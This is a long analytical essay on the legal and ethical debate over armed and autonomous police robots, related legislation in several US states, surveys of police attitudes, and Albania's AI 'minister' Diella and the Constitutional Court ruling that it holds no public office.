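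Some manufacturers have set their own limits. In 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their machines. But Ghost Robotics has demonstrated a robot with a gun, and companies can change their policies. Adam Bry, the chief executive of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, said in 2026 that it was misguided for a company to ban customers from uses it dislikes. He was answering a question about the armed forces, so EFF's fear that police drones will follow is an inference, but it is reasonable where company policy is the main safeguard.

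### Reasonable force from a safe distance

American courts accept that an officer's force can be reasonable even when it turns out to be a mistake, because officers decide under stress and in fear for their lives. Joh argues that robots upset this reasoning. If software makes the decision, it feels no fear, so the law should perhaps allow force in fewer circumstances. If a person makes the decision from a safe place, that person may feel some stress but cannot claim to be in danger. A court might therefore need to be less willing to accept fear as a justification, but more lenient about what the operator failed to notice, because remote operators may see less than an officer in the room would.

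Whether police can justify using force through a robot depends heavily on the facts. Suppose a man who has shot at police is alone in a flat with a rifle. Officers have emptied the building and taken cover, and an operator in the next street has driven an armed robot to his door. Officers who had to enter could cite the danger of being shot, but the operator cannot. Under *Graham v. Connor*, the seriousness of the crime and the man's resistance both count in favour of force, but he threatens the officers only if they choose to go in, and for the moment he threatens nobody else. Under the UN's test of necessity, the police should wait as long as waiting might work. American law is less demanding, and a court could decide either way.

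If someone shoots at a human officer, the officer could shoot back. But the law values life above property, so Joh reasons that if robots are merely property, they should not be allowed to defend themselves against people. Joh doubts that courts will necessarily treat robots as mere property, and considers whether a robot might use proportionate, non-lethal force to avoid being destroyed, perhaps with a human's authorisation. Isaacs and colleagues think an attack on a robot hardly justifies force against the attacker.

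The answer changes if the man is about to shoot a hostage. American law permits deadly force against someone who threatens serious harm to officers or to others, and the hostage is still in danger even if the operator is safe. Joh's argument therefore rules out self-defence as a reason for force, but not the defence of other people.

Dallas falls between these cases. Johnson had just killed five people and might have shot anyone who approached, but it is less clear whom he threatened while police had him contained. The grand jury decided only whether to bring criminal charges, so its decision does not set a legal standard for when other police departments could reasonably carry out a similar killing.

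Isaacs and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue more broadly that rules limiting what police may do, such as the requirement for a warrant to search a home, should generally apply to robots, because an unjustified search is just as harmful when a machine carries it out. Other rules, like the one that allows pat-downs for weapons, give police extra powers because their work is dangerous, and lawmakers should not extend those to robots without a new reason. This is probably the best legal argument for the middle position.

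### What legislatures have done

Federal aviation rules already prohibit armed drones, according to a survey by Isaacs and colleagues from about 2023. Seven states had also addressed weapons on drones by then, but there was very little regulation of police robots on the ground. Joh warned in 2016 that leaving the subject to local departments would produce a patchwork of rules. She suggested that the federal government fund police robots only for departments with guidelines on deadly force.

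Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously approved Assembly Bill 2681, a ban on armed robots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. Governing quotes Newsom's argument that police sometimes need remotely operated robots "to deploy less-lethal force". This supports permitting some robots with tear gas or Tasers, but not robots that kill or that decide for themselves when to use force, so a narrower ban could have met his objection.

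In Massachusetts, a first bill failed in the 2023–24 session, although a committee had recommended it and Boston Dynamics and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported it. In May 2026, the state's House of Representatives passed a new version 155 to 1. It would ban anyone from making, selling, owning or operating a robot or drone with a weapon, and anyone convicted would serve at least 18 months. It would also ban using robots to restrain people.

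Athol Daily News (2026) reported that police could still use weaponised robots for bomb disposal or against imminent threats. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* is narrower. When someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, police may use an armed robot to destroy property, which would presumably let them blow open a door. The bill has no exception for using the weapon on a person. Under that wording, the Dallas bombing would have been a crime, and so would the pinning of the suspect in Lubbock, because the ban on restraint applies to officials too. The difficult case would be an explosive that destroys a wall with a gunman behind it, because police could call this destruction of property even if they expected the blast to kill him.

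In July 2026, the bill was before a state Senate committee, and the formal session was due to end on the 31st. It does not seem to have become law. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, wrote for EFF on 30 November that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. That claim is too broad if the federal rule on drones still stands, but it suggests that no state had adopted a comprehensive ban by then.

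New York proposals differ in what they would ban. Senate Bill 6418 would have banned armed police robots, unarmed ones that could injure someone, and the use of robots for surveillance (Tenth Amendment Center, 2022). The surveillance ban goes well beyond the middle position, which accepts robots that watch. Governing reports on a later bill that would ban police robots that are armed or might cause injury. A separate measure would ban civilians from arming robots, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

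New York City has also considered banning armed police robots. In March 2021, two council members introduced a bill that Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model for other governments. In 2026 another member, Jennifer Gutierrez, planned a bill that would stop the city's police from arming robots or using them in ways likely to injure people. Police policy already forbids arming them, but the department could change it without a vote. The bill would not apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. Drones are the type of robot that American police are adopting fastest.

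### What Chinese officers think of unarmed robots

Researchers have seldom asked police officers what they think of the robots they would work beside. For *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing* (2026), Chen, Wu and colleagues surveyed 1,194 sworn officers in a provincial capital in northern China in May 2025. Each officer watched two 30-second simulations. In one, a friendly-looking "service robot" comforted a girl who could not find her parents. In the other, a "crime-fighting robot" met a suspicious person in a dark alley, gathered intelligence and used facial recognition. The officers rated each robot on seven statements, such as whether it would improve efficiency and whether the public could trust it. Total scores could range from 7 to 42.

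The officers liked both robots. The service robot averaged 31.45 and the crime-fighting robot 32.01, well above the midpoint of 24.5. The difference between the two robots was statistically significant but tiny, at less than a tenth of a point per statement on a six-point scale. The service robot's video apparently came first for everyone, which may explain part of the difference. Officers who knew more about AI, had more training in it or felt more support from their organisation tended to approve of both robots more. Officers under greater stress did too, which the researchers had not expected; they suggest these officers may see the robots as a way to lighten their workload.

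The survey probably overstates officers' enthusiasm. The researchers recruited through police groups on WeChat, a messaging service, and acknowledge that officers who answer a survey about AI may be unusually keen on technology or unusually compliant. Modernising the police with technology is also a government priority in China, which may have discouraged criticism even though the survey was anonymous.

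Neither robot described in the paper used force, so the survey cannot show whether officers would want one that did. It does suggest that police in at least one city might accept robots that only help and watch. The officers also tended to agree that the robots would not infringe citizens' rights, but people scanned by a robot in an alley might disagree.

### The cost of a ban in a hostage case

The middle position looks least attractive when a gunman barricaded with hostages has begun to kill them. An armed robot might reach him when officers could not, or could only at great risk to their lives. Under the moratorium, police could send a robot to look into the room and relay their words to him, but it could not use force to stop him. If officers then arrived too late, people would have died because of the moratorium.

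Such cases seem to be very rare. Police departments have had bomb disposal robots throughout the decade since Dallas, and in most places little in the law stopped them from using one to kill, but none has done so. Fear of criticism may have held some back, but if police often needed robots to kill, there would probably have been more than one case in ten years. Officers could also still use force themselves under a ban, so it would endanger only people whom a robot could save and officers could not.

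Unarmed robots can sometimes do more than watch. In 2016, a Los Angeles County robot disarmed a suspect with a mechanical claw, which the moratorium would probably allow if the claw touched only the gun. It is less clear whether police could send in a robot to block a school shooter's path, as in McClurg and Wagner's experiment, because under the Policing Project's rule on contact, a robot should not obstruct a person's movement. The exception for keeping people away from a hazard might apply if the shooter counts as the hazard, but a legislature would do better to permit this explicitly, since blocking a shooter is one of the most useful things an unarmed robot could do.

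A visible failure could also end the ban. Isaacs and colleagues imagine the law stopping police from using an armed robot that could have saved many lives, and public anger then leading to hasty deregulation. Joh expects similar pressure once criminals start using armed robots. Isaacs and colleagues reply that an armed police robot would offset the criminal's advantage only if it could disable the criminal's machine. The moratorium leaves room for disabling machines, since its first clause concerns weapons for use against a person.

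For places that decide to allow robotic force anyway, Isaacs and colleagues propose much stricter rules than those for officers. Operators would have to try hard to calm the situation first, because they are in no danger. Lawmakers might permit force only where it replaces a deadlier kind, such as a Taser instead of a gun. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use and certified that it followed the guidelines. Every use would then receive an independent, public review.

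### Whether exceptions would widen

EFF opposes even narrow exceptions because police tend to find everyday uses for equipment they acquired for emergencies. Its examples are military-grade Predator drones flying over protests and a police drone passing an activist's window. Both involve surveillance, which police can expand quietly, but a killing by robot draws national attention. The long gap since Dallas suggests that one lethal use does not quickly lead to others.

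The risk is greater with weapons that police regard as mild. Tasers and tear gas are useful against uncooperative people, who are much more common than gunmen with hostages. Police could use a robot armed with either weapon every week without attracting much notice. Joh adds that the line between lethal and less-lethal weapons is unclear, since at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers. Newsom's exception for less-lethal force may therefore be harder to limit than an exception for killing a hostage-taker, even though it sounds more cautious.

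## The case for keeping enforcement in human hands

Opponents of machine enforcement want a person to make every decision to stop, fine, seize or shoot someone, even if that makes enforcement somewhat less safe or consistent. This goes further than a ban on armed robots. Some opponents doubt that a machine could ever do the job well. Others would object even to a machine that never made a mistake, because of what they think people owe one another when they use force, or because they distrust the police forces that would own it.

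### Social understanding and moral judgement

Police officers spend much of their day on situations that no statute describes. For example, when two brothers are shouting on a pavement, an officer has to work out whether they are fighting, joking or grieving, and whether stepping in would calm them or make things worse. *Why police robots will not become human-like*, a 2026 paper in the journal AI & Society, argues that policing needs social understanding and moral judgement, which machines lack. If machines can never acquire them, police robots will remain unfit for the decisions where enforcement power matters most.

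Force is the clearest example. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, starts from the fact that violence is usually unacceptable for people and robots alike, but that the state allows police to use it when they need to protect someone from an immediate threat. An officer relying on this exception has to judge what another person is about to do. Software could probably learn to recognise two raised hands, but it is much harder to recognise that a driver has lowered one hand because the officer just told him to unfasten his seat belt.

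An earlier conference paper, Asaro's *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, considers whether robots in the foreseeable future could meet the legal and moral requirements for police use of force, or whether legislators would need to revise the law to suit robots, as some people have proposed. Revising the law looks dangerous, because a law rewritten around what sensors can detect would probably protect people less than one written around what officers ought to notice.

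Supporters of machine police can reply that a robot does not have to be like a human to do an officer's job, and that human officers misread people too. They can also point to the speed of progress. Software already answers tourists' questions in Hangzhou and explains the rules to merchants in Shanghai. AI systems advanced so quickly in 2026, above all in mathematics and programming, that anyone who says what they will never do needs a much stronger reason than someone who says what they do not do now.

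Answers in mathematics and programming are easier to check than most policing decisions. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid, and developers can run a program to see whether it works. But no test can show whether an officer should have let a frightened teenager go home, and reasonable people will disagree about it afterwards. This makes it harder to train a machine for such decisions and to show that the training worked. Neither is impossible, though, since a city could ask panels of experienced officers and residents to judge a machine's choices in thousands of recorded encounters.

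British researchers are now examining much more modest work. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, identify 15 policing tasks that language models could perform in England and Wales, along with 17 risks and more than 40 examples of how those risks could affect a criminal case. One task is transcription. In PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026), a participant in a policing exercise warns that regional accents, shouting, whispering and background noise affect how well the software performs. Police meet many people in these conditions, and judging whether someone meant a shout as a threat is far harder than transcribing it.

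So the capacity argument gives good reason to withhold enforcement power from machines now, but not from one that had passed fair and demanding tests.

### Whether a machine can respect the person it harms

Other opponents are less concerned with how often a machine would make mistakes than with letting it use force at all. They hold that whoever kills or seizes a person should be able to understand what a human life is, and that a machine cannot. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets by processing sensor data, without human input. On this view, such a weapon detects a person only as a pattern in the data and has no understanding of what that person stands to lose. Human Rights Watch expects law enforcement agencies as well as armies to use these weapons, and points out that human rights law applies in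 peace as well as in war.

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, applied the argument to policing. In *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, Heyns (2016) sees even stronger reasons for concern in policing than in war, because police have a duty to protect the public. That duty covers suspects too. Heyns concludes that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement.

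Heyns does not reject all robots. He accepts that when humans keep meaningful control, a machine's autonomy can increase their own, but he says they should then meet higher standards of responsibility. This fits Joh's point that a robot's remote operator cannot claim to be in danger.

The case for human enforcement can be made even if machines make no errors. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter from Leiden University, accepts that autonomous weapons could comply with the rules for fighting a war. It argues that humans should still decide wherever a situation involves complex and conflicting values, because leaving those decisions to machines would violate human dignity.

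The case of Roger Fortson, an American airman whom a Florida deputy shot and killed in 2024, shows the problem with arguing that only someone who can grasp what a life is should use lethal force. The deputy presumably could, but shot Fortson anyway. If a machine would have been less likely to shoot him, it is hard to see how sparing him would have shown less respect than killing him did. MacIntosh's view that the right decision matters more than who makes it is most convincing in this case.

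A defender of dignity can answer that a deputy who fires too soon could have seen the person in front of him but failed to. Fortson's family can blame the deputy for that failure. A machine cannot fail in this way because it never had the ability, so a society that used machines to kill would have given up demanding that whoever kills see the person first. Everyone living under the machines would bear that loss, including people the machines never harm.

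This is a real loss, but it would be strange to accept many more deaths to avoid it. However, the political science blog Duck of Minerva observes that a robot able to deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver a non-lethal one, such as tear gas or a flashbang. If so, a machine's decision to kill will rarely be the only way to save a life, and a rule against such decisions would lead to fewer deaths than it might first seem.

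Dignity matters less as the harm becomes smaller and easier to undo. A court can free and compensate someone whom a machine detained by mistake, but it cannot bring back someone whom a machine killed. Few people feel degraded when a camera catches them speeding. An arrest falls between a killing and a speeding ticket, since it involves physical restraint and the person may need to explain that they are ill, pregnant or looking for a lost child. A machine that could not understand the explanation would make the harm worse.

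Keeping a human in control doesn't remove every concern about dignity. About 60 American police departments use Spot, a robot the size of a German Shepherd, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, Co-Director says* (2025). Ryan Calo, a co-director of the lab, thinks overuse of robots "will further dehumanize police to the public". His worry applies even when an officer steers the robot throughout, because the person in front of it still sees a machine and can't appeal to an officer face to face.

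### Acting in the public's name

A lawful arrest by an officer is an act of the state, and in a democracy the state acts for its citizens. In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh expects that some future police robots will be intelligent machines capable of using "legitimate coercive force". A group of legal theorists would question whether that force is legitimate. Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* that decisions by AI algorithms cannot count as public decisions, those made in the name of the public.

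An official can speak for the public by setting personal preferences aside and asking what the public's laws and purposes require. Citizens can then regard the decision as in some sense their own, even when they dislike it. An algorithm turns data into an output without asking this question. Dorfman and Harel argue that handing decisions to algorithms distances the public from what the state does, until the decisions are no longer the public's own.

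In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed a private company to run a prison. The court's president reasoned that imprisonment by a company seeking profit violates a prisoner's liberty more than imprisonment by the state, even if life inside the two prisons is identical. Anyone who is convinced that it matters who holds this power has a reason to worry about machine police, however well the machines behave.

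Better technology would not meet the objection. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) made a case similar to Dorfman and Harel's about public administration, and predicted that the problem would probably persist even after engineers had overcome bias and opacity. Courts usually hear a different kind of complaint. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a system that combined government databases to look for welfare fraud, mainly because citizens could not find out how it reached its results. A government could fix that by publishing the method, but the system would still not be a public official.

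The argument from public authority is strong against machines that exercise discretion but weak against machines that apply precise rules. The hardest case for it is a traffic light, which orders drivers to stop all day without any official considering a particular driver, yet nobody thinks its orders lack public authority. This is probably because officials have already decided that drivers must stop on red and chosen the timing, and the light only carries out those decisions. Hangzhou's robots are similar in one respect. They cannot stop anyone, which Popa notes is part of their design, so they have no discretion over it. By contrast, a robot in Shenzhen that flags a passer-by for "abnormal" behaviour may be applying a standard that no legislator or officer has ever stated.

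A deeper objection is that institutional roles carry duties as well as powers. The philosopher John Searle held that roles such as judge or police officer exist because people collectively recognise them and the powers that go with them. If so, a public that recognised a robot as an officer might make it one. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, discusses whether robots could occupy such roles. A legislature could pass a law giving a robot the power to arrest, but the law could not make the robot understand that it owed anything to the person arrested.

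A government that accepts the argument can still use machines to gather evidence, if it leaves each decision to an official who really considers it. This takes less staff time than it sounds. If each of the Hangzhou robots' 230,000 reminders had been a proposed fine and an officer had spent a minute on it, the work would have taken some 3,800 hours, or about five officers working full time over the same four and a half months. A minute is enough to check a picture of an e-bike rider without a helmet. An arrest would need more time, but police make far fewer arrests.

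### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that those who judge others should be open to being judged in turn. Their main example is the jury, where a juror who convicts a neighbour this year could be the defendant next year and so has reason to think "that could have been me". Judgement then becomes a form of self-rule, in which citizens impose on others only what others could impose on them. They do not think juries were created for this reason, but they consider it one of the best reasons to keep them. A machine never stands trial, and they suggest, partly in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once robots can also be defendants.

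The best reply comes from Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, who argues that role reversal is a means to further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. Suppose its purpose is to restrain cruelty and carelessness. Human judges may need the thought of being tried themselves to keep their tempers and prejudices in check. A machine with neither might treat defendants just as well without ever facing trial.

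Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that mercy, which role reversal makes possible, is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. They would reserve some areas of judgement for humans even if machines became better in every measurable respect.

If a woman without a helmet is rushing a sick child to hospital on an e-bike, an officer who has children may wave her on. A programmer could tell a robot to do the same in medical emergencies, but she could then claim the exception as a right, and nobody has a right to mercy. In cases that no programmer foresaw, a robot running a language model might still respond to a plea and let the rider go, and she would reach the hospital just as fast. However, the robot, unlike the officer, could never have been in her place. She probably would not care about that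 difference, but it may matter more to a community that wants its members to judge one another knowing that they could have been in the same position.

The role-reversal argument also fits juries better than police. Jurors return to ordinary life after the trial, while officers are professionals whom American law often shields from liability. A driver treated roughly by an officer cannot expect to trade places with that officer. If role reversal is a good reason to keep robots out of enforcement, it is also a good reason to hold officers to the same law as everyone else.

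### Roboticists who refuse to work with police

Some opponents of police robots object mainly to the agencies that would own them. In 2020, during the protests over police killings in the United States, robotics researchers published *No Justice, No Robots*, an open letter with 110 listed signatories, many of them doctoral students. The signatories refuse to help carry out or publish research on robotics or AI done in collaboration with state and local police, or with federal agencies such as those that enforce immigration law. They also refuse funding for projects expressly meant to develop such technology for these agencies. Signatories at universities pledge to petition their institutions to cut ties with agencies that have shown brutality, prejudice or white supremacist tendencies.

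The letter concedes that some researchers do valuable work with police and that some departments have not shown brutality. It calls legislation the strongest protection and asks for proper training where police will get robots anyway. The campaign's leaders later took a harder line. In *No Justice, No Robots*, a paper with the same title as the letter, Williams and Haring (2023) argue that no collaboration between roboticists and American police can be justified.

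They start with the philosopher David Danks's definition of trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because of justified beliefs that the other party has suitable dispositions. They argue that nobody should collaborate without this kind of trust, and that a roboticist needs to have it in the officer, the department and policing as an institution. A decent lieutenant in a good department is therefore not enough if the roboticist can't also trust the institution.

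Williams and Haring imagine a roboticist who wants to build a bomb disposal robot with a police lieutenant. The lieutenant's department, or another that later acquires the robot, could misuse it. In 2018, police in Maine used a robot carrying explosives to bomb the home of a mentally ill resident. The collaboration may also make the police look more respectable than they deserve, and it may discourage students from communities that police have mistreated from entering robotics, which already attracts too few of them. These last two risks remain even if police only ever use the robot to dispose of bombs.

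Williams and Haring's evidence about the institution is partly historical, including the descent of Southern police forces from slave patrols, and partly about how policing works now. Federal grants have rewarded departments for the number of drug arrests they make. According to figures they take from the reform group Campaign Zero, civilians in Los Angeles won 5 per cent of their complaints against the police, 1 per cent of those about force and none of those about discrimination. Williams and Haring do not expect reform to change this, because reforms tend to give police more money and more to do, and the people who should enforce the reforms are unable or unwilling to do so.

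Bomb disposal is the greatest difficulty for Williams and Haring's position. They accept that robots are useful for this and for helping children give accurate testimony, but they want other institutions, such as social services, to take over the work that needs them. Social workers could interview children, but it is much less clear who would deal with bombs in the meantime, and without a robot somebody may have to walk up to one. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same police misconduct, treating it as a reason to put robots where officers now meet the public.

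Roboticists' refusal to help would also probably not keep robots out of police hands. Williams and Haring reply that police need roboticists' help because robots are specialised, and that nobody builds a Taser-armed robot by accident. They make an exception for cheap general-purpose drones, but that exception is large because many American departments now fly them. Police had also received about 700 robots from the Pentagon's surplus programme by 2016. Dallas police turned a bomb disposal robot into a weapon without a roboticist's help.

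Manufacturers have more leverage than academics but have promised less. Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities* contains the 2022 pledge against arming robots and recognises that untrustworthy people could use them to violate civil rights. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, welcomed the pledge but pointed out that it covers only one class of general-purpose robot and leaves companies free to work with police on others.

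Williams and Haring go too far when they let researchers treat the absence of published data on a department's conduct as evidence of bad dispositions. Many departments do hide misconduct, but a small one may just keep poor records. The more modest part of their case doesn't need this step, because a lack of good grounds for trusting a department is already a reason not to give it a weapon or a face recognition system, though a much weaker reason to withhold a bomb disposal robot. Their evidence also covers only American police, so anyone applying the argument in Singapore or Hangzhou would need local evidence.

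### If the machine judged better than any officer

Suppose years of fair testing showed that a machine would wrongly shoot one person for every five whom officers wrongly shot, and that it was also better at calming quarrels and spotting lies. The capacity argument would fail because its main premise would be false. The dignity argument would still stand, but its supporters would have to explain to the families of the four additional victims why a human decision had been worth the difference, and most people would probably not accept their explanation.

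The arguments from public authority and role reversal do not depend on error rates, so these results would not refute them, though they could still be outweighed. Dorfman and Harel say that the lack of a public decision bears on whether using AI is legitimate and desirable, which leaves room for other important considerations, such as saving lives. Citizens might reasonably vote to give up some authorship of police decisions in return for fewer wrongful deaths. They would have much less reason to do so for parking fines, where the machine's better judgement would prevent little harm.

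Much of Williams and Haring's evidence concerns officers' violence and bias, which would matter less if officers no longer made the decisions. But part of their argument would still apply, because even a machine that judged each encounter perfectly would go where its owners sent it and enforce the laws they chose. If a police force wanted to keep one community under control, a tireless and accurate machine would help it more than a clumsy one.

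Even with such a machine, a city could require both it and an officer to approve before anyone fired, rather than choose between them. If the machine would have blocked four of the five wrongful shootings, this rule would prevent those four, and a person would still decide on every shot. But people would sometimes die because the machine blocked a shot at someone who really was about to kill. The rule would also fail if officers stopped using their own judgment and fired whenever the machine approved.

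## Whether an AI system should hold public office

An AI system can take part in government in three ways. It can advise, as when a minister asks it to summarise the evidence on a new tax and then decides alone. It can make limited decisions under an official who sets the rules, answers for the results and can reverse its decisions. For example, it might check whether companies bidding for a public contract have paid their taxes and exclude those that have not. Or it can govern, choosing laws and priorities for a whole population with no human able to overrule it.

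A system's title is a poor guide to how much power it has. If a minister approves whatever the software recommends, the software in effect decides. Albania's Diella comes close to the opposite case, a system that has a minister's title but decides nothing.

### The case for an AI official

The main argument for AI officials is that they would be harder to corrupt. A minister who awards contracts has relatives, friends and party donors who may want one. Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, calls Albania a country of cousins, where wholly fair dealings are difficult because everyone knows someone, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*. Software has no relatives or friends to favor, no children anyone could threaten, and no use for a bribe. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* adds that standard procedures for judging bids could weaken patronage networks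 by leaving officials less discretion.

A single system can also apply the same standard to every bid, whereas twenty officials might each apply a different one. Auditors can check the system's consistency by submitting the same bid under two company names and comparing the scores. This test wouldn't work on a minister, who would remember the first bid. Software could also compare every price in a tender with thousands of earlier contracts in an afternoon, while a national audit office can usually examine only a sample.

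These advantages matter most when somebody has already settled the criteria. An honest and consistent system is a good choice for checking whether a bidder has paid its taxes. It has no obvious advantage in deciding whether a country should spend more on roads or on hospitals, because even honest people disagree about that. The case for an AI governor therefore also depends on the claim that AI would choose better policies than people do.

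Some evidence for that claim comes from *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), for which Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had people play an online game in small groups. Players received unequal amounts of money and chose how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was then shared out among them. The researchers trained an AI system to design a sharing rule that players would vote for. Its rule made up for some of the initial inequality and penalised players who contributed little, and it won a majority of votes against rules that humans had designed.

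This result is impressive for AI as a designer of policy, but the players chose the rule by voting. They could also see within minutes how much they earned under each rule, whereas voters may wait a decade to learn whether a pension reform worked. Koster and colleagues did not take the result as support for government by AI.

A second experiment supports using AI as an adviser. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues used a language model to write statements of what groups of British participants could agree on about divisive political questions. Participants tended to prefer these statements to ones written by human mediators, and they remained free to reject the model's statements.

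The public may be more willing than the researchers to let AI systems hold public office. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI system that had access to their data. Fifty-one per cent of Europeans and 75 per cent of people in China were in favour, while 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. The survey averaged about 250 respondents per country, so a national figure could easily be wrong by six percentage points.

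The wording makes these answers hard to interpret. It combines AI with a cut in the number of politicians, which can be popular on its own. In 2020, about 70 per cent of Italian voters approved a smaller parliament in a referendum. Support may therefore reflect irritation with politicians more than a wish to be governed by software. The question also leaves out who would build the system and whether voters could remove it. Opinion may also have changed since people began using chatbots every day.

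### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public documents. In September 2025, Rama presented it as the cabinet member overseeing all public procurement. Tirana Times reported that he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Procurement has long been a source of scandal in Albania. Rama wants the country to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU expects it to reduce corruption first.

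Rama gave the avatar part of his own speaking time in parliament, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. It told members from a screen that it had no relatives to favour, no friends to give contracts to and no emotions to cloud its judgement. It also said that being called unconstitutional had hurt it, which is hard to reconcile with its claim to have no emotions. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the AI minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

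Rama also made a much more modest claim, which received less attention than Diella's title. He said that the government was not delegating the responsibility to govern or to make final decisions, and that Diella would process data quickly, which it did better than people. This describes an adviser, or at most a system that makes bounded decisions.

Within months, prosecutors were investigating the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which had built Diella and runs the state's digital infrastructure. SPAK, a special anti-corruption prosecutor's office, had AKSHI's director and deputy director placed under house arrest. According to Tirana Times, prosecutors suspect the two of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing an inquiry by the Organized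 Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), reports that prosecutors allege officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, and that authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

Nobody in the case had been indicted by August 2026, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. In November the former director was still reporting to SPAK under a court order, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*. Although the allegations do not show that anyone has corrupted Diella, they are a reason Albanians might want to know who can change its software.

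Diella's face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha, who sued the government, AKSHI, a state-owned company and Rama in early 2026. Bisha had agreed to be the model for the e-Albania assistant but says nobody asked her about a minister. She wants the court to suspend Diella until a final ruling, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government's media agency called the lawsuit meaningless and welcomed the chance to settle it in court. The suit concerns consent to the use of a person's image, so a win for Bisha might change the avatar without deciding whether software can be a minister.

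### What Diella decides

Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders. In September 2026, a year after Diella's appointment, the economy and innovation minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said that the government aimed to bring AI into public procurement by autumn 2027. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, this is meant to automate procedures, reduce costs and make procurement more transparent. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that, around the same time, the head of the procurement authority described Diella's part in tenders as still under development.

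Diella still mostly does the work it did before it had a ministerial title. Someone who needs a certificate can describe it in ordinary language, and the system finds the right service and helps prepare the document. By September 2025, it had recorded 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the Council of Ministers' own website, quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. In a video message in November 2026, the avatar said the totals had passed 3 million interactions and 160,000 sealed documents. A new version was handling about 20,000 interactions a day. In the same message, reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar said Diella would help transform procurement.

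The sealed documents are the closest Diella comes to exercising public power. A bank or a court may rely on a certificate, so a wrong one could do real harm. But the contents presumably come from state registers, and the system decides little beyond which document the person wants. These totals also measure only use, so they do not show how many people got the right document or how many would have got it as quickly from the old website.

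### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The opposition Democratic Party challenged the appointment in the Constitutional Court. Two presidential decrees of September 2025, one appointing Rama and the other the cabinet, had made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. The 39 lawmakers who brought the case contested this wording, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties with no basis in the constitution or any statute.

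Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported that the court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, which left the decrees in force. In its full reasoning, published on 9 November, the court explained that the decrees could stand because they had not made Diella a minister. The ruling therefore did not approve an AI minister, although the headline could suggest that it did.

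The court decided the case on three procedural grounds and never examined the merits of the opposition's claims, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). The disputed phrase applied only to the prime minister and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review it in the way the lawmakers wanted. The lawmakers also lacked standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees had taken. Finally, the rules on who may hold office did not apply because the decrees had appointed nobody.

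The court described Diella as a computer program with no legal personality, no rights of its own and no capacity to act independently. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes passages in which the court says Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility for any acts. The court saw it as a tool that could help officials process procurement data faster.

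The judges also set limits on how any Albanian authority may use AI. A public power belongs to the body or official that the constitution or a law gives it to, and using software cannot create, enlarge, transfer or replace that power. Officials remain responsible for what they do through the software. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists further conditions, including a clear legal basis, human supervision, protection against bias and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data.

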